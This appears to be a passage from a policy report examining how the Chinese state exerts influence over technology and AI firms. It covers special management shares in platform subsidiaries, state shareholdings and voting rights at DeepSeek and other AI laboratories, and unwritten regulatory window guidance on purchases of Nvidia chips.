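| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | Wangtou Suicheng | January 2023 | Zhou Mo |
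| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | Wangtou Zhicheng | October 2023 | — |

The corporate records are good evidence of who bought what and when, but weaker evidence of who the directors are. Zhou Mo shares a name with a mid-level CAC official, and Shi Yesen with a former executive at a subsidiary of the Beijing broadcaster. Both joined their boards at about the time the state bought its shares, so they are probably the same people, but the identifications are based only on matching names.

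The records contain even less about the rights attached to the shares. The Financial Times describes charter provisions for only one of the five companies, ByteDance, and the others may have agreed to different terms. Kuaishou, a short-video company, has said that the Beijing broadcaster has no veto over its business, according to a Reuters headline that Sayari cites. Kuaishou had reason to reassure its investors in Hong Kong, but the claim is plausible, because a buyer can take a board seat without obtaining a veto. Sayari's *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power*, an advertisement for its research, makes the opposite claim about Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but ByteDance's charter contradicts it.

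Companies had some room to bargain over the buyer. A person close to Tencent told the Financial Times that the group wanted an entity from Shenzhen, its home city, rather than the Beijing fund that had bought into its rivals. Bilibili, a video site, was pushing for a buyer from Shanghai, and the stake in Kuaishou had gone to a city broadcaster. The companies may have expected a local shareholder to care more about their growth and less about the CAC's priorities. Tencent seems not to have got the buyer it wanted, since the one that appeared in October 2023 had links to the same apparent CAC officials as the other Wangtou companies.

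Most of what is known about the state's motives comes from unnamed sources. Two told the Financial Times that the CAC bought into Guangzhou Lujiao to tighten control over content at Youku, Alibaba's video site, and UCWeb, its browser business. People close to ByteDance's subsidiary told Wei that the state's director could veto content on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The charter clauses reported by the Financial Times do not include a veto over individual posts or videos, but the director may not need one, since the director can block the choice of chief censor and run the content committee.

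None of these accounts describes a state director casting a veto. This is weak evidence that the directors have no influence, because board minutes are private and managers may give way before anyone objects, as with Party units. But nobody outside these companies can identify a decision that the state's 1% stake changed.

### The licensing explanation

Defending the special management share, ByteDance told Wei that the subsidiary had to accept it to obtain the licences for its social media apps. It told the Financial Times that the subsidiary held the licences for Douyin and for Toutiao, a news app, and had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". In 2022 ByteDance removed its name from the subsidiary's. Two people briefed on the change said the aim was to distance the Chinese business, and Wu, from the group's products abroad.

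The history of the shares supports this explanation. The 2016 plan offered news sites licences in exchange for shares, and the CAC's clause on the shares is in the article that sets the conditions for a news licence. Yidian Zixun accepted its deal in order to secure video licences, according to people familiar with the deal. A person close to the Tiexue deal expected that every company would eventually have to accept such a share, and thought that doing so early would give a company a competitive advantage.

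But this explanation accounts better for why companies sold the shares than for what the buyers received. ByteDance's charter provides for a vote on mergers, executive pay and investment plans, which a state body that cared only about content would not need. In that respect, the deal looks more like the broader plan for video than the 2016 plan for news sites, which included a promise to leave business decisions alone.

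If companies sell the shares because they need licences, it is unclear how much the shares add to the power that regulators already have. Wei writes that selling a stake to a government entity that asks for one is crucial to staying in business. An agency with that much power over a company could also directly demand that it change its policies. In June 2017 the media regulator issued a public statement ordering Weibo, the video site AcFun and the news portal iFeng to halt video streaming services that broke its rules, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Shutters Video Streaming Services, Tightening Net on Online Media*. Four months later officials were still only discussing a stake in Weibo.

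AI services have faced the same kind of pressure. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, reproduces the store's explanation that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. The removals did not require a vote by any state shareholder.

The shares probably add to state control mainly by putting a director in the room when managers make their plans, whereas a regulator sees a company from outside and mostly after the event. A director can object early and in private, which does much less damage to the share price than a public penalty. The Financial Times and Wei both note that purchases of the shares sped up as Beijing was easing its crackdown on technology companies, after fines and sanctions had frightened foreign investors.

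### Do the shares reach AI models?

The shares matter to AI only if the state's director sits on the board of a company that has some control over a model. The CAC's public register lists a filing entity for each generative AI service, according to DataGuidance's *China*, so in principle anyone can check whether the companies that filed ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's models are among the five subsidiaries in the table.

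The comparison is still incomplete because searches did not establish which entities filed the models of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported that the CAC's first list of AI algorithms, published in June 2023, included 41 companies, among them affiliates of all three groups, but it did not name the affiliates. Searches also found no evidence of a state special management share in whichever entity filed Qwen or Tencent's models.

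ByteDance is the most likely case of overlap. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (November 2025) mentions "Douyin's Skylark", a ByteDance model that Mercedes-Benz uses in its in-car assistant. The subsidiary in which the state holds 1% is now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, so it may well be the company behind the model. However, the group dropped "ByteDance" from the names of several subsidiaries in 2022, and officials may just be using "Douyin" to mean all of its Chinese business.

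Officials are known to have bought a stake in Alibaba's subsidiary Guangzhou Lujiao because of a video site and a browser. Nothing found so far connects the subsidiary to the development of Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. Before the state bought a stake in Tencent's subsidiary Shenzhen Yayue, people at Tencent expected it to buy into one of the company's main operating subsidiaries in China. Shenzhen Yayue may fit that description, but it has no documented role in Tencent's AI models.

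Even a state-owned share in a filing entity would not prove much about state control over training. Han Kun explains that the company offering a service to the public and the company supplying the technology may both have to file, and these can be separate legal entities. According to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, a product that runs on another developer's filed model needs only registration, which is a simpler step. The company on the register may therefore run the chatbot without employing the researchers who trained the model or renting the computers they used. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) also exclude companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A state director in a filing entity might learn about a release in advance and delay it, or press for the withdrawal of a running service,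 but might never see a board paper about a training run that another subsidiary was paying for.

The best evidence that officials wanted more than control of content concerns TikTok. People involved in policy discussions told Wei that the 2021 share purchase at ByteDance was partly meant to give the government a say in what happened to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, a valuable piece of machine learning, after the first Trump administration had tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business. By March 2023 the CAC's nominee on the board was an official from the agency's bureau for data security and algorithm governance. A bureau that oversees algorithms has an obvious interest in large models too.

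ByteDance, however, says the subsidiary has no part in the group's global operations. If that is true, the state's director could not have blocked a sale of TikTok by voting in the subsidiary, because the decision would have belonged to the offshore parent. The director's vote would have mattered only if the sale needed something from the Chinese unit, such as code it owned or engineers it employed. Wei's sources may also have meant some influence other than a vote, such as an official on the board hearing of a planned transfer in time for Beijing to stop it by other means. In either case, the aim was to keep technology in China. Wei's sources do not suggest that anyone planned to use the share to stop ByteDance from developing it.

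### AI start-ups in 2025 and 2026

Sayari suggested in early 2024 that the state could extend the shares from media companies to other industries. Searches found no AI start-up where it had done so by late 2026. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the ownership of DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu that August. It found state money in several, generally invested through funds and partnerships, but described none of the holdings as a special management share.

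The strength of this finding varies by company. It is fairly strong for Moonshot, whose Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders: its founder, Tencent, and individuals, funds and partnerships. A purchase like those at ByteDance or Alibaba would have put a state-owned company on that list. The finding is weaker for MiniMax, because WireScreen's figures cover the listed parent and might not show a 1% stake in a mainland subsidiary. StepFun changed its legal form in April 2026 and its new share register was still pending, so a new state holding could have gone unnoticed. A central state fund holds 0.28% of DeepSeek, with voting rights. That stake is as small as a special management share, but the fund acquired it in an ordinary funding round, and the published rules on special management shares concern news and online publishing.

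Officials may have had little reason to seek special management shares in AI laboratories as well. The shares gave them a position inside companies that published far more news and video every day than any regulator could approve in advance. A laboratory releases a few models a year, and the CAC can examine a public service before launch through the model filing. A board seat would mainly help with areas the filing does not cover, such as training runs, internal research and spending on chips.

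The shares would also be harder to buy at a laboratory. The state could pay 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's unit partly because outside investors held their shares in a separate parent abroad. Among AI start-ups, StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step, and Zhipu listed as a Chinese company. Without an offshore parent, investors own shares in the same entity that holds the licences and employs the staff. At the valuation of about $44 billion that DeepSeek was seeking in May 2026, 1% would cost around $440 million. If a state fund paid a token price instead, the other shareholders would bear the loss directly. At DeepSeek that would mostly be the founder, who holds about four-fifths of the company, but at a listed laboratory it would be public investors, and the company would have to disclose the deal.

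## State money and voting rights at DeepSeek and other AI labs

State investors own roughly 5% of DeepSeek but can vote less than a tenth of that stake. They bought in during two funding rounds in 2026, the company's first with outside money. They paid about the same price as private investors, whereas state bodies paid token sums for some of the 1% stakes in platform subsidiaries. Most of the state investors in DeepSeek got fewer rights than an ordinary shareholder has.

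### Two rounds in five months

DeepSeek closed its first round in June, raising a little over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, reports the terms, citing people familiar with the deal. Outside investors bought in through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They gave up voting rights in DeepSeek and agreed not to sell for five years. In return, they get financial information and priority to invest in later rounds.

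The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central state fund, was the only exception. It invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, received voting rights and was not subject to a lock-up.

The state had seemed likely to play a larger part. In May, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) cited media reports that the state's semiconductor fund was in talks to lead the round. A month later, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang was the largest backer. Neither article explains what happened to the fund's plans. The fund may have disliked the terms, or Liang may have turned it down.

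The October round was twice as large, at 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), and state investors supplied about 27% of it, compared with 2% in June. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the backers include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, names the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life. Each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, and the AI fund paid another 1 billion. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's best chips kept rising in price and it worried about an AI bubble.

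The percentages depend on who counts as a state investor. The 2% for June counts only the AI fund's 1 billion yuan and leaves out several state-owned banks. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that these banks acquired indirect interests through a national environmental fund. DeepSeek has not confirmed the size or terms of either round. The ownership figures are more reliable because they come from the company register.

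### How the partnerships leave the votes with Liang

Tencent and China Mobile have each put billions of yuan into DeepSeek's operating company in Hangzhou, but they invested through limited partnerships, which appear among its shareholders instead of them. In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share the profits, while a general partner runs the business and votes any shares the partnership owns.

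The partnership for the October round owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, and filings published in November list 31 new investors in it. Liang owns 99% of its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce. Before the new investors joined, Chengce held 5,000 yuan (83.33%) of the partnership's 6,000 yuan in registered capital. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Chengce's share has since shrunk to 0.0001%, but that it still manages the partnership. Chengce therefore votes shares for which others paid more than 100 billion yuan, while having about 5,000 yuan of its own at stake. It also runs the partnership from the June round.

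Liang's own stake, direct and indirect, is about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). WireScreen calculated 81.6% in August, which is consistent with this figure after dilution by the new shares. Adding the two partnerships' shares would give Liang control of about 92% of the votes. The true figure may be higher, since he may also control the votes of other early shareholders.

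State investors could in theory gain influence inside the partnership. Its agreement is not public, but such agreements sometimes let limited partners replace the general partner. To do so, the state investors would probably need support from private ones, because China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life together supplied only about a quarter of the October partnership's money.

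杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that at least one state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from entering this arrangement. Other investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that the terms were not negotiable. Those who invested saw little of DeepSeek's internal material, so China Mobile may know hardly more than the public about what the lab is training, despite paying about 8 billion yuan.

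The deal is good evidence that DeepSeek could set commercial terms for state-owned companies, but weaker evidence that it could refuse the government. More investors wanted shares than could get them, so DeepSeek could easily turn any one of them away. A state-owned insurer seeking a good return is in a different position from a regulator making a demand, and nothing in the accounts of the deal suggests that Beijing demanded votes for these investors.

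### How much the AI fund owns

The fund's stake after its second payment is uncertain, but it can be estimated from the register. A Chinese limited company records each shareholder's part of its registered capital, a nominal sum much smaller than what investors pay. DeepSeek's registered capital was 15 million yuan before the June round, 16,447,496 yuan after it and 19,918,707 yuan after the October round. The table shows shares calculated from those totals, assuming that no earlier shareholder bought or sold in between.

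| Shareholder | Registered capital (yuan) | Share in July | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and other early shareholders | 15,000,000 | 91.20% | 75.31% |
| June partnership | about 1,401,000 | 8.52% | 7.04% |
| AI fund, first payment | about 46,000 | 0.28% | 0.23% |
| October partnership | 3,438,974 | — | 17.265% |
| Buyer not identified | about 32,000 | — | 0.16% |

The last row shows the part of the October increase that the new partnership did not buy. If the AI fund bought that part, the fund now owns about 0.39% of DeepSeek, all of it directly.

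That is an inference, but two other sets of figures support it. The 31 investors' stakes in the October partnership add up to 100%, and the AI fund is not among them. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies that the partnership took in about 104.5 billion yuan. The whole round raised 105.5 billion yuan, so about 1 billion came from outside the partnership, which matches the amount the fund reportedly paid.

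It is also possible that Liang or another early shareholder bought the extra shares, or that the fund invested through one of the 31 investors, as 杨 reports some industrial companies had to do. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that investors in the second round received no votes and mentions no exception for the fund. If that is right, the fund votes only its original shares, now 0.23% of the company. The difference hardly matters, because neither figure is close to any threshold in company law.

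The same method puts the state's total stake in DeepSeek at about 4.9%. State investors supplied 27% of the October money, and the October shares make up 17.4% of the company, so those investors own about 4.7% of it. The fund's June shares make up the rest. This estimate is probably a little low because it leaves out state money that reached DeepSeek through private funds.

### What the stake can do under company law

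A shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block a charter change, a merger or a decision to dissolve the company. With 10%, a shareholder can require the company to hold a shareholders' meeting, or can ask a court to dissolve the company if its management has broken down. The AI fund would need about 25 times its present stake to reach 10%, and about 85 times to reach a third. At the October valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, 10% of DeepSeek would cost more than 60 billion yuan.

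Giving the other investors their votes would change little, because even if every outside investor from both rounds voted against Liang, they would have less than 25% of the vote. Liang's own 67.42% is just over the two-thirds needed to change the charter, so Liang can currently do so without the partnerships' votes. A stock market listing would probably make those votes much more important to Liang, since selling even a small batch of new shares would take Liang's own stake below two-thirds.

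Shareholders would not vote on most of what Beijing might want to stop. Managers, supervised by the board, decide whether to start a training run, release a model or keep a service running. Of the four kinds of halt, only closing the lab is normally a matter for shareholders. The fund could not force a closure by voting, and the court procedure is for companies that can no longer function, unlike DeepSeek.

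The fund's rights to information may be more useful. Because it owns shares directly in a limited company, it can read and copy the charter, minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, however small its stake. It can also ask to see the account books, though the company may refuse if it has good reason to suspect an improper purpose. Investors in the partnerships don't have these rights at DeepSeek because they are not its shareholders. Account books that record payments for chips, electricity and rented computing could help officials judge whether a laboratory had stopped a large training run. But officials would learn this late, and might not be able to tell spending on training from the ordinary cost of answering users' questions.

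A listing would weaken that right too. DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company, where only shareholders with at least 3% can ask to see the account books. The fund would then depend mainly on what DeepSeek published, unless it had negotiated better access.

### What nobody outside the deal knows

Accounts of the June deal describe the fund's votes and its freedom to sell, but do not mention a veto, a board seat or any right to information beyond the legal minimum. The fund may have none of these, or it may have all of them under a private shareholder agreement. The people who described the deal to journalists were mostly explaining how it protected Liang's control, and they may not have known the details of the fund's 1 billion yuan investment in a 50 billion yuan round.

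虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, says the fund's special terms give it a vote on matters of computing power. If true, this would matter a great deal, because a laboratory cannot train a large model without buying or renting chips, and a reserved vote on computing could therefore affect training runs directly. But the claim is too weak to rely on. The commentary gives no source for it and notes that the terms of the deal have not been officially confirmed. It also credits Liang with 100% of the votes, which cannot be strictly correct if the fund has any.

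It is also unclear why the fund got an exception. Officials may have wanted a state shareholder with a vote, even a tiny one, in the country's best-known AI laboratory. Alternatively, the fund, like the investor that stayed out in October, could not enter a partnership run by someone else, and DeepSeek made room for it because turning away a national fund would have been awkward. In that case, the fund has a vote only because it owns shares in the normal way. The size of the investment slightly favours the second explanation, since a fund seeking control would probably have asked for more than 0.28%. But a fund that expected to get its influence from a private agreement or its connection to the government would not have needed more.

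The fund's freedom to sell may matter more than its vote. Unlike the fund, investors from the June round cannot sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists earlier, so they cannot threaten to leave. The fund's stake is small, but other investors might read a sudden sale by a national fund as a sign that DeepSeek had lost official support, which could hurt the company just before a listing. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports market talk that DeepSeek plans to apply for a Shanghai listing at the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

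Liang's control of the votes means that no coalition of shareholders can overrule him, even to stop him from giving in to the state. Officials who wanted a decision from DeepSeek's shareholders would have to persuade only Liang.

### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

The state has invested in most of the other leading start-ups, but in different ways. The table uses WireScreen's figures from August 2026 for every company except DeepSeek. WireScreen traces some holdings through several layers of funds, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

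| Laboratory | State stake | How the state holds it | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 5% | Mostly through Liang's partnerships; about 0.4% probably held directly | Liang, with about 92% or more |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Through funds and partnerships | Founder Yang Zhilin has 51.8% of the Beijing company |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Shares in the listed company | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |
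| MiniMax | No figure available | — | Founder Yan Junjie, with 72.1% at listing |

Moonshot has by far the largest state stake of the four, at 18.1%. WireScreen traced it to eighteen government bodies, led by the national pension fund with 7.4% and Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%. They all invested indirectly, through funds that sometimes invested in other funds, and the fund managers decide how to vote. A manager may well listen to a large government investor, but eighteen bodies from different cities and ministries would have to press several managers at once. If they succeeded, their combined stake could require a shareholders' meeting but could not block a charter change.

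Moonshot has taken more state money since the start of 2026. Cheng reports that a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under the Shanghai state investor Guosheng, and China Mobile have become shareholders. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that such investors also bring computing power and data. A laboratory that depends on a shareholder for these has reason to listen to that shareholder, however many votes the shareholder holds.

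A vote in Moonshot's Beijing company may also carry less power than it appears to. Moonshot still had a parent company abroad in August, and the important decisions may be made there. Chinese filings do not cover that parent, so the state's share of its votes is unknown.

State investors have their best chance of winning a vote at Zhipu, which began in Tsinghua's computer science department. Government bodies and the university together hold 8.4%, close to the 10% needed to call a meeting. The eight shareholders who run the company hold 30.2%. That is less than a third of all shares, but only shares voted at a meeting count, so the eight could still block a charter change unless more than about nine-tenths of all shares were voted. They could lose an ordinary vote, such as one to choose directors, if most other shareholders opposed them. But to defeat them, government bodies would need tens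 of percentage points of support from private investors, who would have little reason to help the government slow the company down.

MiniMax is closer to DeepSeek in that one person, Yan, controls it, but Yan does so through a more common arrangement, shares that carry extra votes. After the company issued new shares in July 2026, Yan's companies held 22.7% of the total, and their extra votes still gave Yan control. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. The fifth leading start-up, StepFun, took money from Shanghai state investors and China Life in January 2026, but the size of their stakes is unknown.

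### Are these golden shares?

None of these holdings is known to be a special management share in the legal sense. No source describes the AI fund's investment as made under the news and publishing rules that provide for such shares. The fund also paid the market price, unlike the state buyers at ByteDance, which suggests that its stake is not a special management share. It paid about 1 billion yuan for 0.28% in June, which values DeepSeek at roughly 350 billion yuan. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for about a third of the June partnership's 8.52%, which gives nearly the same valuation.

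A stake could still work like a golden share without being called one. WireScreen describes the fund's stake as the only outside stake with voting rights, which is accurate but makes it sound more powerful than it is. With 0.4% against 92%, the fund cannot decide an ordinary vote. Its stake would work like a golden share only if the fund also had a veto or a director with reserved powers, and there is no good evidence that it has either.

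The state holdings at Moonshot and Zhipu are even less like golden shares. They are larger but appear to be ordinary investments, and at Moonshot the government's votes go through fund managers. At DeepSeek, Liang's own company, Chengce, has the most voting power relative to the capital it contributed. It put in about 5,000 yuan and votes 17% of the shares.

Better evidence would most likely come from a prospectus. A company applying to list in Shanghai has to describe its main shareholders and any special rights they hold, so if DeepSeek applies, its prospectus should show whether the fund has a veto. Until then, the best reading is that the state has a financial interest in DeepSeek's success and limited access to its accounts, but no power as a shareholder to stop its work.

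## Window guidance: unwritten instructions from regulators

Window guidance lets a regulator tell a company's managers what to do without owning shares in the company. The regulator usually does not publish the guidance or cite a law. Chinese officials first used it to steer bank lending, and since 2024 they have also used it to steer technology companies, including DeepSeek, away from American AI chips. These instructions are the best available test of how AI companies respond to an unwritten order.

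### How the practice works in bank lending

"Window guidance" is a translation from Japanese. *Out of the window?* (Dikau and Volz, 2021) cites a definition of it as a policy of "benevolent compulsion" that persuades banks to follow official guidelines. China's central bank adopted window guidance in 1998, when it abolished a plan that directly controlled how much the state-owned banks lent. Its officials now hold monthly meetings with commercial banks, as Chen, Funke and colleagues explain in *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (2020). The officials tell the banks how much to lend and sometimes which industries should get more or less. They mainly guide the four largest state-owned banks, but also smaller ones.

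The central bank's quarterly reports list the kinds of lending it wants to encourage or discourage, so the general direction of window guidance is public despite its reputation for secrecy. Dikau and Volz found that most of the reports from 2007 to 2014 discouraged loans to heavily polluting industries. The reports don't necessarily show what an official asked of a particular bank.

Chen and colleagues tested whether banks followed the central bank's guidance. They scored the guidance for each quarter from 1998 to 2016 on a five-point scale, from strongly discouraging credit to strongly encouraging it. Comparing these scores directly with lending would be misleading, because the central bank changes its guidance in response to the economy, which also affects lending. So they predicted each quarter's guidance from the previous quarter's score and forecasts of inflation and output, and treated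 any difference between the actual and predicted scores as a surprise. The surprises helped predict later lending, but lending did not help predict the surprises. This suggests that the guidance influenced lending, although the researchers warn that other factors may have affected both.

They also found that state-owned banks generally complied more than other banks, though lending by both groups moved in the same direction. These findings don't provide a compliance rate, which would require a list of the instructions given to each bank and a record of what each bank did. Dikau and Volz read the reports and interviewed 13 officials and market experts, but they could not measure the effect of guidance on green lending because the guidance was too informal and the government was pursuing the same goal through other policies.

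Banks comply partly because of political rank. The governor of the central bank outranks the heads of the state-owned banks, and Chen and colleagues attribute some of the policy's success to this. The founder of a private technology company holds no such post, but the company still needs approvals from regulators, such as a model filing for a new public service, and an unhappy agency can delay them. The agency can also choose which rule breaches to pursue. Zhipu has warned investors about this risk and has good reason to stay on good terms with regulators.

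A manager who ignores an instruction about chips may face a penalty over data or content months later, and would struggle to prove the two were connected. Didi's experience after listing in New York in 2021, despite a warning from regulators, gave other companies reason to take that risk seriously.

Window guidance weakens when firms can get what they want elsewhere. Dikau and Volz expect it to become less effective in China as companies raise more money from stock and bond markets, which would leave banks with less control over who gets funding. Regulators face a similar problem with chips, since a company that cannot import them directly may be able to buy them through a middleman or use them in a data centre abroad.

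### Three instructions about weaker chips

The American company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers prefer for training. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions that it could still sell there. China's government wants its companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and has said that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk.

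The first known instruction concerned the H20, one of the weaker versions. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that regulators including the industry ministry had been discouraging companies from buying it. They did not ban it, partly because they did not want to hold back China's own AI developers. Some companies ignored the guidance and kept buying H20s, while also buying Huawei chips to keep officials happy. This was a sensible hedge, since officials had apparently set no limit on H20 purchases, which made it hard to accuse a company of buying too many.

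The second instruction came in August 2025, shortly after the United States reversed its ban on the H20. According to Bloomberg, Chinese authorities sent companies letters asking why they needed the chip when Chinese alternatives existed, and discouraging its use most strongly in work for the government. The public again learned of this from unnamed sources.

Officials asked questions instead of issuing an order, but the effect was much larger this time. *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters report published in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes H20 sales as blocked in practice from around August. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. The letters may have worked better than general discouragement because companies had to give their reasons to officials,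 who could later reject those reasons. Officials may also have stopped deliveries in ways that never became public.

The CAC gave the clearest of the three instructions in September 2025, when it told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders. The Financial Times reported this, citing unnamed sources. It also reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with server suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after hearing from the CAC.

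How much the companies gave up is less clear. According to a Korean news report, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), Chinese firms had been reluctant to buy the RTX Pro 6000D because they thought it too expensive for its performance. The two accounts are compatible, since tens of thousands of chips is a small order for companies of this size. But if the companies never much wanted the chip, cancelling their orders is weak evidence of obedience.

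### The H200: a pause, then rationing

The H200 was a harder test because Chinese companies badly wanted it. It performs about six times as well as the H20 and is much better suited to training large models. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China. Chinese companies soon ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

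Nusca (2026) reported in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* that Chinese officials asked some companies in early January 2026 to halt their orders of Nvidia's H200 chip. Later that month, according to The Standard, customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

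The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. It was also unclear whether it covered orders already placed. The sources did not identify the agency that called the meetings. Customs, the industry ministry and the NDRC had not responded to questions when Reuters published its report.

The vagueness of "unless necessary" may have been useful to regulators. Any company that had ordered H200s could argue that it needed them, but a cautious manager would ask officials first rather than rely on that argument. The phrase could therefore make companies seek permission before any agency had written rules for granting it. Beijing would also have had more trouble relaxing a published ban when Chinese chips ran short, or trading it away in talks with Washington.

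Officials were slow to give permission. By late January they had approved a first batch of purchases, but a news report in the LexisNexis database described their criteria as unknown. In May Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales to China, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was unsure whether China would allow any imports.

In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. They had to say how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). They also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Game-changer?*. The newspaper's own source confirmed the easing. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half the number of newer Nvidia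 processors that a single large data centre can use.

Both articles drew on a report by The Information, an American technology publication, which cited two unnamed people. If these sources were right, regulators have given DeepSeek direct instructions about the chips it may buy. Regulators would also learn about DeepSeek's plans through the approval process, since the company would have to explain what it wanted the chips for. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has received any H200s under this arrangement.

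In mid-July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, and that regulators had said they could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. By then the unwritten pause had become something closer to a permit system. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes officials licensing each import separately.

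About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but Beijing still had not approved bulk imports.

Later that month Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the three months to late October.

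The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the stockpile. At $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Perhaps many of the chips in Hong Kong still belonged to suppliers, or Nvidia recorded their sale in another category. The estimate of 600,000 may also be wrong.

Nvidia's financial accounts are the best independent check on the reported restrictions, because nearly all the other evidence comes from unnamed people. Some of them may work for companies that wanted to appear obedient, or for officials who wanted Washington to hear of the restrictions. The accounts confirm that no H200 revenue had come from China by May, but they don't show how much of the delay Beijing caused, because the United States had attached its own conditions to the sales.

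### When companies comply

The chip instructions suggest that companies are more likely to comply when an instruction is specific, it comes from a regulator with power over them, and somebody can check whether they have obeyed. The table shows how each instruction was worded, how officials could check compliance, and what happened next.

| Instruction | Wording | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
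| H20, 2024 | General discouragement | None known | Some companies kept buying |
| H20, August 2025 | Letters questioning purchases | Companies' answers | Nvidia's sales collapsed |
| RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Stop testing and cancel orders | Server suppliers | Companies stopped |
| H200, January 2026 | Do not buy unless necessary | Customs | Almost no imports before July |
| H200, July 2026 | Buy limited numbers with approval | Customs | About 10,000 each for several companies |

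The contrast between the first and third instructions fits the pattern best. In 2024 regulators expressed a general preference, which some companies ignored. A year later, companies complied when the CAC named a product and told them exactly what to do. They also had good reason to comply because the CAC handles the filings they need for public AI services.

The other cases fit this explanation less well. Purchases almost stopped after the August 2025 letters and the January 2026 instruction, though both were vague. The regulator's power doesn't explain why the 2024 guidance failed either, because the industry ministry also issues licences that internet companies need. Specific wording and a powerful regulator may help, but the regulator's ability to check compliance seems to matter more.

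When customs officers block a chip, the companies that go without it have not chosen to obey. Orders for more than two million H200s suggest that many companies would have bought the chip if they could. The events of January 2026 are therefore good evidence that China can control its border, but weak evidence that AI companies follow unwritten instructions. The H20 letters are better evidence of obedience, since some companies had defied officials to buy the same chip a year earlier, though officials may have blocked H20 sales too.

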